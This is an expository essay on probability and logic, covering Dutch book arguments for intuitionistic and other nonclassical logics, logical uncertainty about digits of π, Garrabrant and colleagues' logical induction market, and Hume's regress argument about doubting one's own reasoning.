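Intuitionists, who think that a mathematical claim is true only if it has a proof, object that this argument produces two candidates without showing which one works. Unlike Hobbes, they can point to a step they reject. They won't assert that r is either rational or irrational until somebody proves one or the other, though they don't deny it. (Mathematicians have since proved that r is irrational.)

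A bookie who wants to show that she is unreasonable needs bets that lose her money whatever happens. To find them, the bookie must first list the possible outcomes and what each bet pays in each one. A bookie who lists only "r is rational" and "r is irrational" has already assumed excluded middle.

### Bets that nobody settles

In practice, a bet pays when somebody finds out that it has won. Weatherson (2001), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, takes this point from Harman and builds a theory of probability on it.

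Let φ be the claim that Hobbes really swore at the Pythagorean theorem in a gentleman's library. Suppose a person prices a $1 bet on φ at 30 cents, on not-φ at 30 cents, and on "φ or not φ" at $1. A bookie buys the bets on φ and not-φ from her for 60 cents in total.

| What historians establish | Bet on φ pays | Bet on not-φ pays | Bookie's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story is true | $1 | $0 | +$0.40 |
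| The story is false | $0 | $1 | +$0.40 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | −$0.60 |

The usual Dutch book argument leaves out the last row. When that row is included, the bookie has no sure profit, because payment may never come. A delay alone wouldn't remove the profit, since Weatherson lets the winner's dollar earn interest from the day of the bet. He agrees with Harman that using the standard argument against such prices would be "blatantly question-begging", since it assumes that "φ or not φ" is a logical truth.

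These prices alone don't show that the person's credences are unusual. She might have a credence of 0.5 in the story and think historians have a 0.6 chance of settling the matter, whether or not the story is true. Each bet is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 × $1 = $0.30 to her, although her credences in φ and not-φ add up to 1. The example threatens the ordinary laws of probability only if her credences are her betting prices, as de Finetti thought, or if truth is nothing more than what people can verify. Weatherson is writing mainly for readers who already hold views like these.

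### When does "φ or not φ" pay?

The bookie could also trade in the third bet, so it matters when that bet pays. One rule is to pay it at once, on the ground that logic alone guarantees it. The three rows of the table then give payouts of (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) for φ, not-φ and "φ or not φ". With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, their average is

0.3 × (1, 0, 1) + 0.3 × (0, 1, 1) + 0.4 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.3, 0.3, 1).

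Her prices are a weighted average of the possible payouts, so no Dutch book exists.

Under this rule, half of the additivity axiom survives. If A and B are incompatible,

P(A) + P(B) ≤ P(A or B).

The race between Juniper and Marlow shows why. Suppose the stewards might announce that one of these two horses won without saying which. Someone who buys the single bets for 40 and 20 cents and sells the combined bet for 50 still loses at least 10 cents, because any announcement that makes a single bet pay makes the combined bet pay too. But someone who prices the combined bet at 70 cents is safe from a sure loss. To exploit them, the bookie would have to sell them the combined bet and buy the two single bets, and he would lose 90 cents if the stewards never named the winner.

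The statistician Glenn Shafer defended credences of this kind. He thought that people with no evidence for a claim should give it a credence of 0, even if they also have no evidence against it. Someone who knows nothing about φ would then have credences of 0 in φ, 0 in not-φ and 1 in "φ or not φ".

Weatherson uses a different rule, on which a bet on "A or B" pays only when the bet on A or the bet on B does. This matches how intuitionists understand "or". Under this rule, a bookie can exploit the prices 0.3, 0.3 and 1. He sells the person the bet on "φ or not φ" for $1 and buys the other two from her for 60 cents. If one of those two ever pays, he collects $1 and pays it back to her on the bet he sold. If neither does, no more money changes hands. He keeps 40 cents in either case. To be safe, she has to lower her price for "φ or not φ" to 60 cents.

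So Weatherson keeps additivity and gives up certainty about excluded middle. He states his axioms so that any logic can be plugged into them:

- A logical falsehood has credence 0.
- A logical truth has credence 1.
- If B follows from A, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
- For any A and B, P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

The last axiom can be applied with φ as A and not-φ as B. In both logics, "φ and not φ" has credence 0. In classical logic, "φ or not φ" has credence 1, so the credences in φ and not-φ must add up to 1. In intuitionistic logic they can add up to less.

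To justify the last axiom, Weatherson compares two pairs of bets. One pair is a bet on A and a bet on B, and the other is a bet on "A or B" and a bet on "A and B". At every stage of an investigation, the two pairs have paid the same total. A person who values the pairs differently is therefore valuing the same winnings differently. He proves that people avoid all such conflicts if and only if their credences obey the intuitionistic axioms. The proof assumes that the value of several bets is the sum of their separate values, which he admits is unrealistic.

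The third axiom matters most for someone who rejects a rule of proof. In classical logic, "r is not irrational" and "r is rational" are equivalent. For an intuitionist, the second follows only once somebody has found the two whole numbers. Before anyone had settled the matter, she might have priced a bet on "r is rational" at 30 cents and one on "r is not irrational" at 50. A classical bookie would buy the first bet from her, sell her the second, and expect to keep the 20-cent difference. But if someone had then shown, without finding the two numbers, that r could not be irrational, the bookie would by her rules have owed her $1 and collected nothing on his own bet, for a net loss of 80 cents. His profit is certain only if "r is not irrational" implies "r is rational", which is the step she rejects.

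### Dutch books for other logics

*A note on the Dutch Book method* (Paris, 2001) gives a general proof of the Dutch book theorem that also yields versions of probability for several logics besides intuitionistic logic. These include paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction doesn't entail everything.

Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, explains the result in terms of weighted averages. Suppose we list, for each possible case, what a bet on each claim pays, from $0 to $1. A person avoids a Dutch book if and only if their credences are a weighted average of these lists. De Finetti's triangle worked in the same way, and the reasoning doesn't require the cases to be classical.

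Williams also gives conditions under which Paris's work yields axioms like Weatherson's. Every payout must be 0 or 1, and B must follow from A exactly when B never pays less than A. "A and B" must pay 1 exactly when both parts do, and "A or B" must pay 0 exactly when both parts do. Classical and intuitionistic logic can both meet these conditions, and so can some logics with a third status besides true and false.

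One of Williams's examples is a colour swatch called Patchy, on the border between red and orange. Philosophers disagree about the status of "Patchy is red", and each view suggests a different way to settle bets on it.

| View of the borderline case | "Red" pays | "Not red" pays | "Red or not red" pays | "Red and not red" pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both true and false | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
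| Half true | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Depends on where one draws the line | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the view in the last row, "red or not red" is true because it is true wherever one draws the line, although neither "red" nor "not red" is true wherever one draws it. The credences that avoid a sure loss on that view are the kind Shafer defended. Someone who is certain that Patchy is borderline can have the credences in any of these rows without facing a sure loss, provided the bookie settles bets by the view in that row. On the view in the second row, she could even be certain that Patchy is both red and not red.

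Milne, in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions*, applies the method to fuzzy logics, which allow many degrees of truth. It works for logics in which the values of "A and B" and "A or B" always have the same sum as the values of A and B. But when a bet can pay part of the prize, we can infer less from its price about what a person thinks. A price of 50 cents for a bet on "Patchy is red" could mean that she is certain it is half true, or that she thinks it equally likely to be wholly true or wholly false.

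The bookie's payments might also fail to match the ideal credences, which are those of someone who knew everything. Williams imagines a case in which the ideal credence in a half-true claim is 0.5, but a bet on the claim pays nothing. A credence of 0.5 would then be perfectly accurate and still lead to a sure loss. The conflict disappears if the payments match the ideal credences, but Williams leaves open whether they must match and, if so, why. If the ideal credences determine the payments, the bookie has to know what people should believe before he can settle the bets, so his profit can't be what makes their beliefs wrong.

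These theorems protect people who are confident of an unusual logic, but someone who is undecided between logics is in a more awkward position. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 that classical logic applies to Patchy and 0.1 that "Patchy is red or not red" is neither true nor false. Her credence in that claim should be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A classical bookie would pay her 90 cents for the $1 bet on it and count on making 10 cents, but she thinks he has a one in ten chance of losing his money.

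Williams thinks doubts about classical logic can be reasonable, and he can't see why even superhuman processing power would make anyone certain of it. Williamson's Stephen, who worried about borderline vixens, had such doubts. Williams suggests listing every case the person regards as open, including the non-classical ones. The resulting constraints on her credences may be very weak, but her credences on the supposition that classical logic is correct must obey the ordinary laws of probability.

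### Which truths may the bookie use?

Two people who share a logic can still disagree about what makes a loss certain. If the second axiom covers only tautologies, a person can obey it while doubting that somebody owns a Honda if Elizabeth does. This conditional is a logical truth, but it can't be proved in propositional logic. Extending the axiom to all logical truths rules out this doubt, but it doesn't settle the example about red and green.

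Extending it to every necessary truth goes too far. Many philosophers think that water is necessarily H₂O, because nothing with a different composition would be water. Suppose someone who has never studied chemistry has a credence of 0.2 that water is H₂O and sells a $1 bet on it for 20 cents. She loses 80 cents in every possible world. But the bookie needed to know some chemistry, much as he would need to know that a restaurant was closed, so she is ignorant rather than irrational.

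One might count a loss as certain only if a mechanical test could confirm it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. Requiring such a test would therefore fit neither of the wider versions of the axiom.

The philosopher Anna Mahtani concludes in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* that such theorems can't justify any principle of rationality. A loss is "guaranteed" if it occurs in every case on some list, and there are many possible lists. If the list contains every possible world, anyone who doubts that George Orwell is Eric Blair faces a sure loss, since the two names belong to the same man. Someone who is unsure of her own credences also faces a sure loss if the list contains only worlds where she has the credences she actually has.

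Mahtani considers three responses. The first is to combine the readings. If a sure loss on any one reading made a person irrational, almost everyone would be irrational, because one possible list contains only the actual world. If irrationality required a sure loss on every reading, nobody would be irrational. The second is to accept every reading and give "irrational" a different meaning on each, but the word would then mean very little. The third is to choose the right reading. Mahtani thinks philosophers do this by checking on which reading the people they already consider irrational face a sure loss. That begs the question against anyone who disagrees about those people.

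She had earlier proposed her own reading, on which the bookie sees only the logical form of a person's beliefs. Pust, in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, illustrates it with Alan, who has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all whales are. The bookie sees only W and not-W, and for all he knows, W means that all fish are pencils. He can still sell Alan both bets for $1.10 in total and pay back $1, whichever one wins. On this reading, the doubt about Orwell is harmless, because the bookie can't tell that the two names refer to one person.

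The proposal was also meant to protect people who are unsure of their own credences. Charlotte has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city, but a credence of 0.2 that her credence is something other than 0.75. A bookie who knows her credences can sell her a bet on this second claim for 20 cents, which she is bound to lose. But if he sees only logical form, he can't be sure what the word "credence" means. If it meant half of a person's actual credence, Charlotte's would be 0.375 and she would win the bet.

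Pust objects that the bookie now has too little information. Someone might have a credence of 0.4 that Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, but only 0.2 that Ann is taller than Carl. These credences are incoherent, but a bookie who sees only the logical form can't tell "is taller than" from "will beat at tennis". If the sentences were about tennis, the same bets wouldn't guarantee him a profit. One could give him more information by counting more words as logical terms. But some logicians study a logic of credence, and if "my current credence" is a logical term, the bookie can exploit Charlotte again. Pust sees no principled reason to exclude such logics.

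Pust would instead let the bookie rely on whatever a person can work out without observing the world beyond her own credences. This explains why the bookie may use facts about "taller than" but not chemistry. Mahtani doubts that there is any reason to adopt such a reading apart from the verdicts it gives. That seems too pessimistic in the case of water, because a Dutch book is supposed to expose a fault in the credences themselves, and a bookie who needs laboratory findings hasn't exposed one. Her objection is much harder to answer when the dispute is about logic, because a classical logician and an intuitionist disagree about what one can work out by thought alone. Restricting the bookie to logical form doesn't help either, since he still has to know what "or" and "not" mean.

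### What a bookie can show a dissenter

A bookie can hold people to rules that they accept. The intuitionist may price "r is not irrational" above "r is rational", but not below it. Anyone who finds two whole numbers whose ratio is r has refuted the claim that r is irrational, so by her own rules a bet on "r is rational" never pays unless a bet on "r is not irrational" pays too. If she priced "r is rational" at 50 cents and "r is not irrational" at 30, the bookie would have a sure profit of 20 cents that she could not dispute.

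She also has no excuse when a finite calculation will settle the question. Intuitionists accept that any given whole number is either prime or not, because anyone can in principle check. Someone who sold bets on "n is prime" and "n is not prime" for 30 cents each, with a computer ready to check, would lose 40 cents under either classical or intuitionistic logic. Most everyday bets can also be settled, including those on horse races with competent stewards.

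When two sides dispute a bet's terms, they can write them down. McGee could bet on conditionals under the logicians' definition of "if" without changing his mind about the ordinary word. An intuitionist could likewise accept a contract under which "φ or not φ" pays $1 today. She should be willing to pay a dollar for it, but the contract would give her no new reason to believe in excluded middle.

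## What should one believe before a proof is found?

People who agree completely about logic can still be unsure what follows from what they know. Nobody disputes the rules for calculating the digits of π, but few people could say offhand whether the 87,653rd digit is a 7. This is logical uncertainty, where what people know already determines the answer but they haven't worked it out.

In 1967 the American statistician Leonard Savage complained that, to comply fully with the theory of probability, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π must calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. In the same passage, which the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking quotes, Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

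Suppose she may name any digit and wins $1 if she is right. A guess wins her 10 cents on average, and a calculation wins her the dollar. So the calculation is worth 90 cents to her, and she shouldn't make it if it costs $2. This conclusion is sensible, but it depends on her having a credence of 0.1 in each digit, which the theory rules out if its axioms cover mathematical truths.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give a short argument for this. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ" does too. Coherence therefore requires

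P(φ) ≥ P(1 + 1 = 2).

If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to its denial. Someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain about every digit of π. The theory requires everyone to meet the ideal of logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and seeing everything that follows from one's beliefs.

Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for learning from evidence, doesn't help here. Suppose someone can't predict a computer's output because the input came from a coin toss they didn't see. They can learn the result of the toss only by looking, and the theorem shows how to adjust their credences when they do. But if they know both the program and the input and haven't worked out the output, they can learn it by thinking, without observing anything new. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of learning, because a coherent person would already know the output.

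Scientists, like mathematicians, make such discoveries. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. When Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity implies the extra shift, physicists counted this old observation as strong new evidence for the theory. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen the implication as soon as anyone stated the theory, and so would have learned nothing from Einstein's calculation.

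Some philosophers, including Declan Smithies, accept logical omniscience as an ideal that nobody attains. But an ideal of certainty about every digit doesn't help someone who has to choose a credence now. Someone who gives each possible digit a credence of 0.1 and someone who is wrongly convinced that the digit is a 9 also make the same sort of mistake by this standard, though most people would trust only the first with a bet.

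### A bookie who has done the mathematics

Suppose A and B are conjectures and A implies B, but a bettor hasn't noticed this. She has a credence of 0.5 in each. Since she sees no connection between them, her credence in "A and B" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A bookie who knows about the implication sells her a $1 bet on A for 50 cents and buys a $1 bet on "A and B" from her for 25 cents. After both trades, she is down 25 cents.

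| Case | Her bet on A pays | She owes on "A and B" | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both true | $1 | $1 | −$0.25 |
| A is false | $0 | $0 | −$0.25 |
| A is true and B is false | $1 | $0 | +$0.75 |

The deal looks fair to her, because she gives the last row a credence of 0.25, and 0.25 × $0.75 − 0.75 × $0.25 = $0. The bookie knows that the last row can't happen, so he is certain to make 25 cents.

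The bookie who knows that A implies B may just be better informed than the bettor, like one who knows that a restaurant is closed. The usual objection is that the restaurant could have been open, whereas A could never have been true without B. The difference is real, but the bettor can't detect it. To her, the implication is just another thing she doesn't know, like whether the restaurant is open.

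Pust's proposal doesn't protect her, because it lets the bookie use whatever a person can work out without observing the world. Given enough time, she could have worked out the implication, or even the 87,653rd digit of π, so the bookie may use either.

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, has suggested a stricter condition, that the bookie should know no more logic than the bettor. He imagines a computer program that searches for contradictions, and considers what credences a person should have given what the program has found so far:

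- Every credence is between 0 and 1.
- If the program has derived a contradiction from the denial of a claim, that claim has credence 1.
- If it has derived a contradiction from two claims together, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the two credences.

These are the ordinary axioms with "the program has found a contradiction" in place of "there is a contradiction". They don't require the bettor to change her credences until somebody discovers that A can't be true without B. If she then removes the case where A is true and B is false, and keeps the other three in proportion, each gets 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. Her credences become 1/3 in A, 2/3 in B and 1/3 in "A and B", and the bookie can no longer exploit them.

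Demski also wanted to show that she ought to revise her credences in this way, as if the discovery were ordinary evidence. For that he needed a bookie who could observe the results of searches and draw conclusions that the bettor couldn't yet draw. He admitted that his only justification for giving the bookie this power was that it made the argument work.

It seems right to judge whether her credences are at fault by whether a bookie with the same knowledge could exploit them. Awkwardly, though, such a bookie could hardly exploit someone who never thinks about logic. MacFarlane objected for a similar reason to bridge principles that apply only to known consequences.

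### Asking less of the bettor

Hacking responded to Savage by requiring credences to respect only the implications that a person knows. He pointed out that someone can know A and know that B follows from A, yet not know B because they have never considered the two together. Unlike the Tortoise, who refused to take such a step, this person would infer B as soon as somebody pointed out the connection.

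In 1950 the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a weaker kind of coherence for reasoners with limited time. He later allowed probabilities to change through thought alone. In chess, for example, perfect play from a given position always leads to the same result, but a player's credence that White can force a win may reasonably rise and fall as she analyses more moves.

Good also invented the "statistician's stooge", an assistant who deliberately withholds some information from the statistician. A stooge could help Savage's bettor by looking up the digit, sealing it in an envelope and telling her only that the envelope contains a digit from 0 to 9. She can then be unsure what is in the envelope without being unsure about arithmetic, and a credence of 0.1 in each digit is coherent. But this works only if she ignores that the digit comes from π. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019),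 in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, associate the stooge with a failure of total evidence, the principle that people should base their credences on everything they know.

The other existing strategy they examine relaxes the rule that anyone with credences in some claims must also have credences in every combination of them built with "and", "or" and "not". The bettor could then have a credence of 0.5 in A and 0.5 in B but none in "A and B". This would deprive the bookie of one of his two bets, but the bettor would have no answer if a friend asked how likely both conjectures were to be true.

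Seidenfeld and colleagues propose measuring the incoherence of her credences and using that as a guide. The bookie's guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes, which was about 13 cents for the traveller waiting for Ann, illustrates the idea. Suppose the digit is 7 and the bettor has a credence of 0.1 in each digit. A bookie who knows the answer does best by buying only the bet on 7, for 10 cents, and makes 90 cents per dollar. If she then works out that the digit is odd and moves to 0.2 in each odd digit, he makes only 80 cents. Her thinking has made her less incoherent, although she still doesn't know the answer. But nobody can calculate these figures without knowing the digit, and a lucky guesser who was certain of 7 would score better than she does.

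In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, the logician Haim Gaifman applied the laws of probability only to a limited stock of sentences, and only as far as the reasoner can make deductions. A reasoner who can deduce more must therefore meet more requirements. Gaifman accepted that credences would shift with the context, since the stock depends on what the person is thinking about.

These proposals excuse people for missing an implication, and most require them to revise their beliefs once they find it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such a rule leaves open what to believe in the meantime. Hacking's rule, for example, would allow someone a credence of 0.99 that a remote digit of π is a 9 if they knew nothing to the contrary. Mathematicians also treat some unproved claims as much better supported than others. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie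 within a fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence that infinitely many pairs are just two apart. Zhang's result doesn't imply this, so a rule about known implications can't explain why the result should count as evidence.

### A market in theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the bookie but limited his computing time. They imagined a market that opens every day, forever.

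Each day begins with a finite list of proved sentences, and the list grows from day to day. On day n it might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters, so a theorem whose shortest proof has a million characters would be added on day one million.

The market also has a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in the language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a credence.

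The traders are computer programs. Every day each trader receives the history of prices, including that day's, and places orders to buy or sell shares. A trader must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it takes to choose its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Traders can therefore do more calculation on later days, but they can't complete calculations whose length grows faster than any fixed power of n.

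A trader's shares have a total value under each assignment of truth and falsehood to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far. As the list of theorems grows, it rules out more assignments, and the trader's possible gains and losses change.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose a trader makes the bookie's deal every day, selling A at 50 cents and buying "A and B" at 25 cents, and a proof that A implies B appears on day 10. After nine days, the trader would have lost 9 × $0.75 = $6.75 if A were true and B were false. The proof rules out that case, so every deal, including the first nine, is worth 25 cents. If the prices never change, the trader has made $25 by day 100 and $250 by day 1,000, and it has never risked more than $6.75.

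If the prices become coherent on day 21, the trader keeps its $5 from the first twenty deals but makes nothing more from that pair of sentences, which doesn't count as exploitation. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and prices that meet it are called a logical inductor. A reasoner that meets the criterion can still make mistakes and lose money through them, but it can't keep losing money to the same trader without limit.

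Traders can profit even from bets that nobody ever settles. Suppose a trader spends $5 on ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, and that "φ or ψ" is later proved but neither φ nor ψ is ever proved on its own. At least one must be true, so the shares are together worth at least $10.

### Finding prices that nobody can exploit

It isn't obvious that such prices exist, since there are infinitely many traders and each can react to the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that they do by describing a program that calculates them.

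With one trader and one sentence, we can adjust any price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at that price, or subtracting the number it would sell, while keeping the result between $0 and $1. If the trader's orders change smoothly with the price, this rule leaves at least one price unchanged. At that price, the trader doesn't trade, buys shares at $1, or sells them for nothing, so it can't make a profit. For example, a trader that buys 0.6 − p shares at price p, and sells when that number is negative, stops trading at 60 cents. A theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that such prices also exist for many sentences at once.

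Orders have to change smoothly with the price because some sentences are about the market itself. One example is "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If a trader bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price, no price would be stable. At 49 cents the sentence would be true and worth buying, and at 50 cents it would be false and worth selling. If traders have to reduce their orders gradually as the price approaches 50 cents, the price can settle there.

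The program looks for suitable prices by trying one set of fractions after another until it finds some that are close enough. It allows the trader a possible gain of at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, so the total gain is always less than

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1.

To deal with every trader at once, the program combines them into one fund. It goes through all pairs of a computer program and a time limit, and stops any program that exceeds its limit. It gives the traders budgets, so that one trader's losses can't cancel another's profits, and scales down later traders' orders so that the combined total stays finite. If any trader could make unlimited profits with bounded losses, the fund would receive a fixed fraction of those profits, less at most $2 in losses from the other traders, so its profits would be unlimited too. But the program sets prices at which the fund never makes more than $1,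 so no trader exploits the market.

### Trust before proof

Many other results follow from the criterion, and they are usually proved by describing a trader that would profit if the result were false. For example, the price of each sentence eventually settles down. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents each time with only 40 cents at risk.

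The settled prices are coherent. Theorems end up at $1 and sentences the axioms refute end up at $0. A sentence the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between the two. If its price sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on. The trader would spend no more than $1 in total and own more and more shares, each of which might still be worth a dollar. The profit is not certain, since the sentence might be false, so exploiting the market is easier than making a Dutch book against it.

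Eventual coherence alone is a modest achievement. If one priced every sentence at $0 and raised the price to $1 when a proof was found, theorems would end up with the right price. Garrabrant and colleagues' more interesting results concern prices before proofs are found.

Suppose a computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers every input. Let the nth claim be "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2". Each claim is easy to write down, and running the program on that input would prove it, though that might take longer than the age of the universe. The price of the nth claim on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs take. If the prices kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the proof, collect at least 10 cents of profit, and start again.

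Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan, often without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had proved it. Like Hardy's trust, a high price is not a proof, but it depends on how earlier claims of the same kind turned out, which is how people often judge a conjecture.

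The market also gives Savage's digit a sensible price. Suppose there is a series of claims that certain digits of π are 7s, with each digit so much further along than the last that no trader can calculate it in time. Suppose also that a tenth of the claims are true and that no efficient method can pick out a group in which 7s are more or less common. The price of the nth claim on day n then approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 6 cents, a trader could make an average profit of about 4 cents a share by buying shares and waiting for old ones to pay before buying more. The price of a claim goes to $0 or $1 only after someone has calculated the digit.

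*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, also emphasises trust in one's own later reasoning. Today's price for a claim comes to match the price one should expect it to have later. Roughly, supposing that a claim will cost more than 95 cents next year, one should already think it at least 95 per cent likely. Mathematicians often treat their own future opinions this way, expecting more thought to bring them closer to the truth.

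### No deadline

These results are about what happens eventually, and the criterion permits any prices on a finite number of days. A logical inductor could price "1 + 1 = 2" at one cent for the first million days, as long as its prices improved afterwards. The criterion therefore can't be used to judge someone who today prices A at 50 cents and "A and B" at 25, even if she learned yesterday that A implies B.

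Adding a general deadline can't fix this. Suppose a formula gave, for any sentence and any margin of error, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence was provable. A computer could then find out whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while watching the price. The search would find a proof if there was one. Otherwise, the price would settle below $1 and eventually fall outside some margin after the deadline for that margin, which would show that no proof existed. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so there is no such formula.

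The program that Garrabrant and colleagues describe is also extremely slow, because it simulates a growing number of traders and finds its prices by brute force. They say that logical inductors are not intended for practical use, and compare their method to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out in full but which has inspired methods that work. They also define "efficient" broadly, so that a trader whose running time grows as n¹⁰⁰ counts as efficient even though it would soon become too slow to run.

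The method also fails to meet Gaifman's 1964 demand that credence in a general claim approach certainty as one checks more and more of its instances. For any particular computation, the price of the claim that it will derive a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic approaches zero. But if those axioms are consistent, the price of the general claim that no contradiction exists never approaches $1, because the axioms can't prove it. Any other computable method that is coherent in the limit also fails to meet Gaifman's demand.

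A more serious gap is that the method doesn't determine which questions are worth thinking about. It assigns prices to sentences regardless of whether anyone needs to know if they are true. Savage wanted a theory that included the cost of calculation, so that his bettor could decide whether to work out her digit. Logical induction supports her credence of 0.1, but it doesn't compare that cost with the prize.

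### Does logic help anyone act?

Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who studies learning agents, argued online in 2019 about whether logical reasoning has any useful connection with acting well.

Kosoy prefers to start from a standard of success, often a regret bound, which limits how far an agent's results can fall short of the best it could have achieved. She thinks there are natural models of how good predictions lead to good results. She wasn't convinced that anyone could give such a model for logic, though she said she would be interested to see one.

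Demski thinks logic helps in much the same way as prediction does. An agent can practise on programs it can run, checking its answers, and so learn ways of reasoning that also work on programs too slow to run. Some of those slow programs will bear on what the agent should do. For instance, someone who has just learned the rules of chess could become a much better player by thinking through possible games, without playing an opponent.

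Kosoy agreed that practising on computations was a good idea, but she didn't think it required formal logic. She imagined an agent that can run any program on a computer for a limited time. Suppose the agent has learned that something in its surroundings behaves like a certain short program, but the program runs too slowly for its answers to be useful. In its spare time the agent can learn, without proving a theorem, that a longer program gives the same answers much faster, and it can then act on the faster program's answers.

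One weakness of this example is that two programs can agree on every test and still differ on the next input, which a proof of their equivalence would rule out. But logical inductors also rely on patterns before a proof is found, so this weakness gives Demski little basis for objecting to the example.

He conceded that logical induction is infeasible and so can't be how people estimate the chances that a conjecture is true. He valued it because it helped him understand what it would mean to do this well. Kosoy didn't think logic was the important part, but she said that logical induction had also influenced her by moving her towards models that describe only part of the world. A trader that uses only one pattern in the prices is a model of this kind.

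Savage's example of the bettor gives Kosoy some support. To decide whether to calculate the digit, the bettor needs to know how long such calculations take and what they cost, which she can learn from experience. She also needs a credence in the meantime. Without proving anything, she can arrive at 0.1 by noticing that 7s make up about a tenth of the digits people have already calculated.

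## How sure should one be after checking a proof?

Suppose that Savage's bettor does the calculation and finds that her digit is a 7. She may have made a slip, so she still shouldn't bet her house on it. Hume raised the same worry about proofs in general in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that the rules of mathematics are infallible but that people can make mistakes in applying them. Anyone who reaches a conclusion by proof should therefore consider how often such reasoning has gone wrong before. Because that record can support only a probability, Hume concluded that "all knowledge degenerates into probability".

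Hume applied this even to adding two small numbers. A long addition is a series of short ones, so if every short addition were completely certain, the total would be too. Nobody is completely certain of a long total, so some of the short additions must be less than certain. One could object that the doubt comes from losing one's place in a long column, not from doubting that 2 + 3 = 5, but even then one should have some doubt about the total.

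Millican (2018), in *Hume’s Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, puts a price on such doubt. Suppose someone has solved 95 per cent of quadratic equations correctly in the past, and will lose $1,000 if they get the next one wrong. Insurance against a mistake is then worth 0.05 × $1,000 = $50 to them. As with Sita's book of theorems, they would be wrong to be certain of the solution, even if it is correct.

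### Doubting one's doubts

The figure of 95 per cent is also a judgement, and people make mistakes about their own reliability, so Hume thought that reason requires them to allow for this too. That allowance is another fallible judgement, which needs its own allowance, and so on without end. Each round reduces confidence a little, until the result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence". Hume knew that nobody ends up in this state. He thought that people can no more stop judging than they can stop breathing, and he concluded that belief depends more on feeling than on reasoning.

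In *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, whose title is David Stove's verdict on the regress argument, Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020) find a mathematical error in the regress. Let A be the claim that the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 add up to 500,500, which someone has just worked out by hand. Let B be the judgement that this person's adding is reliable, C the judgement that B is right, and so on. Suppose the person's credence in A should be 0.9 if B is true and 0.5 if B is false, with the same figures at every later stage.

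Several distinguished readers of Hume, including C. S. Peirce and W. V. Quine, took him to be multiplying. On that reading, the credence in A goes from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, then to 0.729, and eventually to zero. But this leaves out the chance that A is true even though B is false. If P(A | B) stands for the credence in A on the supposition that B is true, the correct rule is

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not-B) × P(not-B).

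Someone who is certain of B has a credence of 0.9 in A. If they begin to doubt B but are certain of C, their credence in B drops to 0.9 and their credence in A to

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86.

Doubting C as well lowers the credence to 0.844. The first drop is 0.04, the second is 0.016, and each later drop is 40 per cent of the one before, so the credence never falls below 5/6. With other figures, further doubts can raise it.

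According to Millican, zero on Hume's probability scale means having no more reason to believe a claim than to disbelieve it, which is a credence of 0.5 on the modern scale. The doubts could bring the credence down to 0.5 only if they were much more damaging, for instance if the credence in A were just 0.1 given that B is false. Such a low credence is hard to justify, because someone who has misjudged their own reliability may be better at adding than they thought.

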